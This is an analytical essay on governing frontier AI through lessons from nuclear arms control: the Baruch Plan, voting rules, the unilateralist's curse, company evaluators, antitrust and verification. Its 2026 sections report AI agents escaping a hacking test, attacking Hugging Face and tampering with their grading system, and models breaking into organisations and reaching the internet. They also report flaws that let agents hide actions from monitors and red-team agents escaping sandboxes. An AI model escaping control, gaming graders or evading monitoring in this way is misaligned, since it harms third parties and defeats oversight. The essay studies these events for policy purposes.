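In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the period from 1944 to 1951. They think early support for international control of nuclear weapons was often "tenuous and cynical", and that it faded because of Cold War tensions, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. They describe policymaking as closer to muddling through than to following a clear strategy.

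Secrecy made the talks harder. Barnard and colleagues warned that the UN commission could not begin its task unless the United States released more information. But Soviet spies had already obtained a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, so secrecy probably did more to weaken the American debate than to keep Stalin from understanding what the United States had.

Domestic politics helps explain the form of the American offer. Baruch wanted to draft his own proposal and feared that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which was already public, would limit him. But ten governments voted for his version, so his additions to the report do not explain why the Soviet Union resisted.

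Stalin's determination is the best-supported explanation, because it could have defeated even a much fairer plan. The United States never tested this by offering to destroy some bombs early, while inspectors started work in both countries, so we can't be sure he would have refused.

### An authority for AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revisit international control in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They compare ways to govern a technology and conclude that rules made below the national level, such as industry standards, are not enough when people gain more from a harmful action than they lose through disapproval.

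One example is a small American drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers meant no harm, but a group that wanted a weapon would not care whether other companies disapproved.

Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues admit an international authority would take a great deal of sovereignty from its members and has no modern precedent. They still think new technologies may require solutions as ambitious as those of 1946. An alternative modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave a small club of advanced countries in charge, which could widen the division between them and everyone else.

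An AI version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan could give an international agency the exclusive right to train models above a certain level of capability. The agency would run the necessary data centres, while countries and companies could keep developing less powerful systems. Anyone else who built a large enough data centre and used it for training would break the rules, whatever they planned to do with the model.

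The "red light" would be much less clear than for uranium, because a large data centre also has ordinary uses. Better training methods could also reduce the number of chips needed, so the agency would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring more ordinary computing under its control.

Spreading the agency's data centres over several countries would also be riskier than spreading nuclear plants. In Baruch's example, a country that seized a plant would still need about a year to make a bomb. A government that seized a data centre might get a finished model it could use at once. A government could instead copy the model's parameters secretly, so the other members would get no warning.

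*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping the dangerous work altogether, which could avoid some of these problems. But an agency that does the research itself can offer its members a share of the results, which may win over countries that would never accept a complete halt.

Timing would affect whether governments considered any such plan. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints Zaidi and Dafoe's two conditions that make radical proposals easier to accept: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics. Both conditions were present after Hiroshima, but AI has had no comparable disaster.

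### Who would vote and who could block

Some writers instead suggest a multinational AI project like CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Both let countries share the cost of technology that many could not easily have built alone, but they gave their members very different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | Who votes | Who can block a decision |
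|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Its members | Any of the five permanent members, on important questions |
| Baruch's plan for punishments | The countries responsible for enforcement | No single country |
| CERN | Each member state has one vote | No single country on most questions, which need a simple majority |
| Intelsat in 1964 | Members, in proportion to their investment | The United States, which had 61 percent of the votes |

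Intelsat's most important decisions required votes totaling at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. As a result, neither the United States, which was the largest member, nor its partners could make these decisions without the other.

An AI project might also divide votes by contribution. Suppose the United States had 55 percent, China 30 percent and all other members together 15 percent. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block it alone, but China could not, because the rest would hold 70 percent. Raising the requirement to 75 percent would give China a veto as well. A small change in the voting rule could decide whether China saw the project as a partnership or as an American organisation it was helping to pay for.

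If each country had one vote, countries that contributed little could outvote the United States and China, so neither power would have much reason to hand over its best technology.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members disagree. Requiring everyone's approval to train a more powerful model means that disagreement stops the training, but requiring it to punish a member for secret training means that the violator can go unpunished. The members could let any major power veto a dangerous step but punish violations by majority vote. Baruch and Gromyko were arguing only about punishment, where a veto weakens control.

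A multinational AI project, whatever its voting rules, would slow a race only if its members also stopped or limited their own frontier work. CERN does not prevent its members from running their own physics laboratories. If governments built a similar AI laboratory but let their companies continue as before, they would add another competitor near the front of the race. In the Armstrong model, adding a competitor usually makes the race more dangerous.

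The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have barred countries from doing dangerous nuclear work outside an international agency, and companies could have taken part in nuclear energy only under licence. Applying the same rule to AI would take away the most valuable part of private AI companies' business. Setting up a joint laboratory like CERN would not require this.

### Power, fairness and sovereignty

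An agency strong enough to prevent a race could itself become dangerous. Baruch wanted his proposed atomic agency to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since otherwise it might not recognise a new threat. An AI agency would have to be similarly advanced. A small group of its officials might then be able to misuse its best model without needing the kind of factories that nuclear weapons require.

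Barnard and colleagues wanted to address this problem by leaving as much work as possible with countries and companies, recruiting staff from many nations and making the agency answer to a UN body. They also relied on spreading plants across different countries to stop any one country from gaining control. An AI agency could adopt the first three ideas fairly easily. But spreading copies of its best model would make theft more likely, while keeping the model in one place would give the host country too much power.

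Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, doubts that a single agency could deal with all the problems AI creates, and expects its members' rival priorities and political values to divide it. The 1946 plan partly answers this objection because it gave the agency only the dangerous work. An AI agency would not need to regulate copyright or medical software, but its members would still have to agree on which models were dangerous.

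Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more practical than a powerful monopoly. Nuclear history supports this, since the IAEA survived with far less power than Baruch's agency would have had. But the IAEA did not stop the arms race between the superpowers. A weaker agency is easier to create partly because it requires less of the countries in the race.

The next problem is fairness. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's technological lead. If an AI authority began by banning new frontier models while American companies kept their existing ones, China would have the same complaint Molotov made in 1946.

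The leader could respond by transferring its own models and chips to the authority in stages, as China accepted limits. But no timetable can make both sides equally safe when one starts well ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. Rivals may therefore find it easier to agree on fair terms once they are closely matched, but by then the race could be at its most dangerous.

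Governments would also have to give up some sovereignty. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants limits on advanced AI, treats governments' reluctance to do this as the main lesson of the Baruch Plan. But it argues that giving up power in arms control is largely symbolic, and that a good agreement can make it politically easier.

That reply may be fair for a treaty that limits missile numbers, but the 1946 plan went much further. Foreign officials would have owned Soviet mines and run plants on Soviet territory. An AI authority would also have to control data centres and decide what some of the world's largest companies could build. The better reply is that countries already stand to lose control if a rival's AI can attack them or if an accident crosses their borders. They might reasonably give up some independence to reduce those dangers, but only if they believed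 the authority could bind their rivals too.

### Where governments stood in 2026

No international authority over AI was close to being created in 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also thought the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. He was therefore willing to discuss the danger, but not to let an international body regulate how American companies dealt with it.

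Some Americans wanted their government to go further. Before the September talks with China, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged the two countries to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. The think tank hoped this would help them keep AI under human control while they competed. Even this proposal was much more modest than the 1946 plan.

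China has been more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. A year later, at the World AI Conference in the same city, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards.

A cooperation body like this could help countries agree on standards and give poorer ones a larger role. But it would be a joint authority only if its members needed its consent for dangerous work. With common standards alone, each government could still decide whether its companies could train a more powerful model.

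In 1946 the United States, which led in nuclear weapons, proposed international control, and the Soviet Union objected. In 2026 the United States was ahead in AI and rejected China's call for common rules. Rules that slow everyone down may disadvantage the leader more, so China's call does not prove that it is more willing to restrain itself. A Chinese offer to let an international body approve the largest training runs in China would be much stronger evidence.

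## Leaving decisions with many governments, companies and nonprofits

Without an international authority, each AI developer decides for itself, within whatever limits its government sets. One argument for keeping this arrangement is that many separate decision-makers can correct each other's mistakes. But they can do this only if they can stop each other, and independent decision-makers usually can't.

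### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each may misjudge its effects. If the step is harmful, one overoptimistic actor is enough to cause the harm. The unilateralist's curse is the resulting tendency for harmful steps to happen too often.

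Suppose each of five actors has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful step safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With ten actors it rises to 65 percent, and with twenty to 88 percent. For *N* actors, each with probability *p* of making the mistake, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

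Requiring more actors to agree makes this mistake much rarer, but it also blocks some beneficial steps. The last column below is based on the assumption that each actor approves a beneficial step 90 percent of the time.

| Who must agree | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.999% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
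| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote does well at both blocking harmful steps and allowing beneficial ones, so unanimity makes sense only when a mistake would be extremely harmful. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, unanimity beats a majority vote only when the harm is at least 47 times as large as the benefit. An ordinary product launch would not meet that threshold, but a step that could cause human extinction might.

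These figures also assume that the actors make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would make the same mistakes, and the harmful step would go ahead 10 percent of the time under every rule. A vote among AI companies would therefore add little protection if they all used the same tests.

### Whether careful actors can avoid it

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This could make distributed decisions safer, but it doesn't always produce agreement, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as it was for Szilard and Joliot-Curie.

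An actor can also correct for the curse by itself. If it is the only one of four that favours a step, it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one example, the actors' estimates have a typical error of 1, and each step is as likely to be good as bad. An actor in a group of four should then go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 1, while a lone actor could go ahead at any estimate above 0. The online post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects actors who ignore their own fallibility, though people often treat it as a flaw of all group action.

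That is a fair correction, but a company that would profit from going ahead has a reason to trust its own optimistic estimate. In the race models, extra competitors also usually make each developer take more risks. The curse would remain even if every developer cared only about the public good.

Groups have sometimes agreed to wait. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. But the field was small, and the scientists were not competing for a trillion-dollar market.

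*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) objects that unilateral action has a good record. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

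Ellsberg's case also differs from a dangerous training run. He revealed what a government was doing, which made it easier for others to stop it. A developer that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who have had no chance to object. Even if developers usually make good decisions, one failure could be irreversible.

### Nuclear weapons in more hands

Nuclear weapons provide decades of evidence about what happens when more governments can each cause a catastrophe. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make the world more stable. Even a small nuclear force can destroy several cities, so a government considering an attack can see that it would lose far more than it could gain. Waltz thought this would make even reckless leaders cautious.

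Scott Sagan disagreed, and the two published their arguments together in 1995. Sagan pointed out that military organisations, with their own routines and interests, control the weapons. Officers may favour striking a rival before it can build a secure force. They may also hide accidents or follow procedures that fail in a crisis. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documented several false alarms and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces, which were among the best funded in the world.

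The history of India and Pakistan gives both Waltz and Sagan some support. The two countries fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and fought again for four days in May 2025. Waltz's supporters can point out that both conflicts stayed limited. Sagan's can reply that nuclear weapons prevented neither conflict and may have encouraged Pakistan's army to think it could safely send troops into Kargil.

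Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weaker evidence for Waltz than it seems. The nuclear states have held their weapons for roughly 500 years combined. If each state had a 0.6 percent chance of using one each year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of no use in all that time. With today's nine nuclear states, that rate would mean about a 5 percent chance each year that at least one uses a weapon, and the record can't rule out a danger that large.

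Waltz's argument only partly applies to AI. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from using AI to attack a rival, but it can't deter accidents, such as a company losing control of a model, because nobody chooses them. Sagan's argument applies more directly, since AI developers also have routines that can fail and reasons to play down their mistakes.

### The submarine B-59

Requiring the consent of several people can also prevent a disaster within a single country. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American sailors dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

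In the popular version of the story, firing the torpedo required three officers to agree. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to fire, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, refused and so prevented a nuclear war.

Much of this comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intelligence team. He recalled that Savitsky, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky talked with the other two officers and then decided to surface, but he did not describe a formal vote. Other Soviet submariners have questioned whether Savitsky gave the order at all, and historians disagree about whether a three-officer rule existed.

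B-59 is therefore weak evidence for any particular voting rule. It does suggest that a decision is safer when someone with enough authority can challenge the person in charge. But the officers shared the heat, fear and lack of news, so they could easily have made the same mistake. Someone outside the submarine would have been a more independent check, if the crew could have reached them.

### What scientists outside government achieved

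Scientists who helped build the bomb tried to influence how governments used it. In June 1945, a committee at the University of Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and start an arms race. The Franck Report recommended first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place. Four scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

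Szilard then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy scientists signed the final version on 17 July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it back until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it. The scientists understood the danger well, but they could not delay the decision or even make sure the president heard them.

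Scientists had more influence on domestic law. After the war, they lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Congress instead passed a law in 1946 that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. But the law also kept strict secrecy and cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, so it did little to slow the arms race.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat first kept quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, then told colleagues when war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues use him as an example of unilateral action and say his disclosure triggered the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss nuclear dangers without speaking for their governments.

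Pugwash may have helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1962, American and Soviet participants at Pugwash suggested placing sealed earthquake detectors on each other's territory to pick up underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left underground testing legal.

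The Pugwash proposal we can trace most easily was therefore not part of the treaty. The Cuban crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout also pushed both governments towards an agreement. Pugwash probably made the talks easier by showing that scientists from the two countries could agree on the technical facts. The nuclear race continued, and most tests moved underground.

### AI companies as checks on themselves

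Nonprofits have more formal power in AI than the atomic scientists had, because two of the leading companies gave it to them. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI for most of its history. In November 2023 its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which could have destroyed the company, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal.

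OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new for-profit company, slightly less than Microsoft's share. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the final terms, the foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

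The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

Both arrangements let someone other than an ordinary investor say no, but neither gives one company any say over another. If OpenAI's foundation stopped a model that a rival was about to match, it would weaken OpenAI's competitive position and might delay the danger by only a few months. Money will also make it harder to say no. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that both companies confidentially filed for stock-market listings in summer 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more.

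Companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the forum's members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their models. This may keep companies from repeating one another's mistakes, but the forum cannot block the release of a model.

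### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can give a second opinion on whether a model is dangerous. If it is, and each of five independent evaluators has a 70 percent chance of noticing, there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one will. Letting many actors go ahead alone is risky for a similar reason, since each additional actor raises the chance that at least one will misjudge the danger.

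In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space and access to its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk. METR may publicly criticise the redactions without revealing the redacted material.

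Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and each still chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still worry about losing access if its report is too harsh.

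OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they were given less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

In an earlier pilot review, METR and another group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

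These evaluators can warn a company's leaders, and sometimes the public, but none of them can order the company to stop. They have better access than Szilard had but little more power over the final decision.

### Who slowed down in 2026

The events of 2026 tested whether companies would restrain themselves without an authority above them. In July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test of their hacking ability, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system grading them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

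In August, OpenAI reacted by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

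Anthropic announced in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for companies to slow down how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and he treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his proposal, and the table compares each step with what had happened by early December.

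| Amodei's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators get employee-level access to companies | Anthropic gave METR this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on narrower terms. |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where necessary | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held safety talks. Six companies signed the White House Accord, which does not limit the pace of development. |
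| Governments coordinate internationally, including with authoritarian countries | The United States and China announced an incident channel and a dialogue, but no plan to slow down. |

Rival leaders Altman, Elon Musk of xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but the research race would continue and the companies' progress would be harder for others to see. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

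Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse a coordinated slowdown. Clubic reports that he argued companies already have a strong incentive to make their models safe, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive works for harm to a company's own customers, but less well for harm to others, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that were not serving a customer.

In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing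 our frontier model training environment* describes the changes it made, including offline environments for training and testing.

OpenAI's two training pauses, about 25 days in total, show that a leading company will stop valuable work when it thinks its own systems are unsafe. That is more restraint than the basic race model would predict. But the pauses ended once OpenAI was satisfied with its repairs, and no rival had promised to wait. Anthropic's pause followed incidents involving its own models, so it isn't clear evidence that one company's restraint led another to slow down.

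Companies did copy each other's promises about evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on how developers behave. He says good practice can spread through hiring, because some recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety measure, and the companies they turn down become more interested in that measure when the recruits tell them why. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can happen but replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race by building frontier models itself. Both effects are plausible, but inexpensive measures are the easiest to copy, and slowing down is very expensive.

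Some critics also doubted the motives behind the call. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could protect its lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times, which similarly called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. A leader could benefit from a general slowdown and still have good reasons to support it.

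### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown but accepted a voluntary agreement on safety. On 29 September, he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe its four layers of control:

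- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The layers could catch different mistakes, but all of them are part of the same company or work for it. If a board committee ignored an auditor's warning, the Accord would give nobody else the power to intervene. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it has no formal enforcement. It also covers only the companies that signed it, which include no Chinese developers.

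CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. The board committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027, which is also the deadline for minimum internal standards. These dates make it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises, but a company could meet all of them and still develop its models as fast as it can.

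The government has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. Amodei wants Congress to go further, and in his second essay he proposes five elements for AI legislation and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states' rules. A law would be more useful than the Accord for slowing a race among American companies, since it could bind a company that didn't want to join.

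### Whether competition law prevents a slowdown

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat joint limits on pace as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

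Companies that coordinate a slowdown risk being sued. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September a plaintiff accused the four companies of doing so, which may have harmed paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, and the companies' public support for the same essay does not prove that they made a deal. But even a weak case could make company lawyers wary of meetings about the pace of AI development.

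Lawyers disagree about how a court should treat a real agreement. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down when they could have talked about joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is already lawful.

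Officials have mostly denied that companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, comparing the combination of regulation and an exemption to "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect existing companies from new competitors. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who previously led that work, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

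In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Companies that discuss safety together can also agree to be less safe, and there is a precedent for this concern. European regulators fined carmakers about $1 billion for using joint work on emissions technology to agree not to do better than the law required.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating information sharing and a joint slowdown as the same kind of cooperation. Rivals can probably share information about threats under existing law. In 2014, the US government said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would explicitly protect sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. Asianet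 Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI thinks its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no antitrust waiver, but those talks seem to concern safety, not a joint slowdown.

An agreement on pace is much riskier, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover the speed of development or the timing of releases. The debate was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether such agreements need special protection. Competition law therefore probably does little to stop companies from sharing safety knowledge, but it hinders the kind of agreement most likely to slow a race.

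Antitrust law isn't the only obstacle. A company can legally slow down by itself, but apart from short pauses, the leading companies have mostly chosen not to. A waiver would let them discuss pace but wouldn't make any of them keep a promise. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. That would also take the decision away from the companies that profit from it, but American law still wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

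### Protection against abuse of power

Having many decision-makers makes it harder for any one agency or company to dominate everyone else, an advantage that better laws might not replace. Competing developers can also expose each other's failures, and people who object to one company's conduct can leave for another. A more dangerous race may be worth accepting for someone who fears tyranny more than accidents.

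But protection against abuse requires that no one can act without scrutiny and that several others can object in time, not that every developer can take a catastrophic risk. A government could limit the most dangerous training to a few licensed developers and still let courts, legislators and independent evaluators examine their work. It could also let some of these bodies stop a training run, with a quick appeal so that one mistaken objection would not block the run for long.

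Such a system would be slower, and it could fail if the government itself abused its power or chose only friendly evaluators. Competition between countries might then be the last protection, as Waltz thought it was for nuclear weapons. But rivals can restrain each other only if they are closely matched, and in the race models, closely matched rivals often take the greatest risks.

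## Checking promises without exposing secrets

Closely matched countries could reduce the danger by agreeing to restrain their developers, but each would want proof that the other was keeping its word. Verification is hard to agree on because inspectors may learn much more about a country than whether it is complying.

### Why arms control is rare

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they both limited their weapons, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) counter that a country could remove this fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

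Inspectors learn more than whether a country is complying. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how well defended it is. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather use what it has learned to attack or to win an arms race than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

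They use a model to work out how much monitoring a deal needs. A country that has promised not to arm can try to do so secretly. In each period, trying costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, monitors detect it with probability τ. Success is worth *G* more to the country than the collapse of the deal. The deal leaves the two sides better off by *S* in total, so *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. If δ is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period, the country keeps its promise when

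δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the country expects to lose by cheating, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or if monitors detect it. The right side is what the country expects to gain. The table uses illustrative values of δ = 0.95, *k* = 0.19 and *S* = 2.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Gain from success (*G*) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
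|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 22% |
| 10% | 10 | 33% |
| 20% | 10 | 88% |

A country that can arm quickly needs much closer monitoring. A country that has promised to have no nuclear weapons also needs much closer monitoring than one allowed to keep a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power more in its case.

The trade-off also sets an upper limit on monitoring. If deterring cheating requires so much monitoring that the inspecting country would gain too large a military advantage, no deal is possible. Without that advantage, enough monitoring would make a deal work however strong the temptation to cheat.

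### What makes a technology hard to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains how two properties of a technology can worsen the trade-off. If its military and civil uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely. If it is also built into much of the economy and the armed forces, that closer examination exposes many unrelated secrets.

Limits on battleships were easy to check because the ships took years to build, usually in the open, and had no civilian equivalent. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited them by treaty without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction.

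The same governments failed to limit aircraft. Factories could quickly switch from civil to military planes, so inspectors would have had to go inside them. The British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

AI looks more like aircraft than battleships, because civilian and military models are often much the same, and one data centre may serve banks and hospitals as well as an army.

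### Satellites and inspectors in the Cold War

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but the talks failed. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began five years later and produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of ballistic missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. By then, each side could count the other's missile silos from space, so neither had to admit inspectors.

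Satellites were much less useful for intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet leaders refused because they thought inspectors would discover the strengths and weaknesses of other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors could have visited factories working on stealth technology and radar.

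The second round led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned the missiles and required much narrower inspections. The United States proposed continuous access to only one production plant. A sensor at the plant's gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the system would catch enough.

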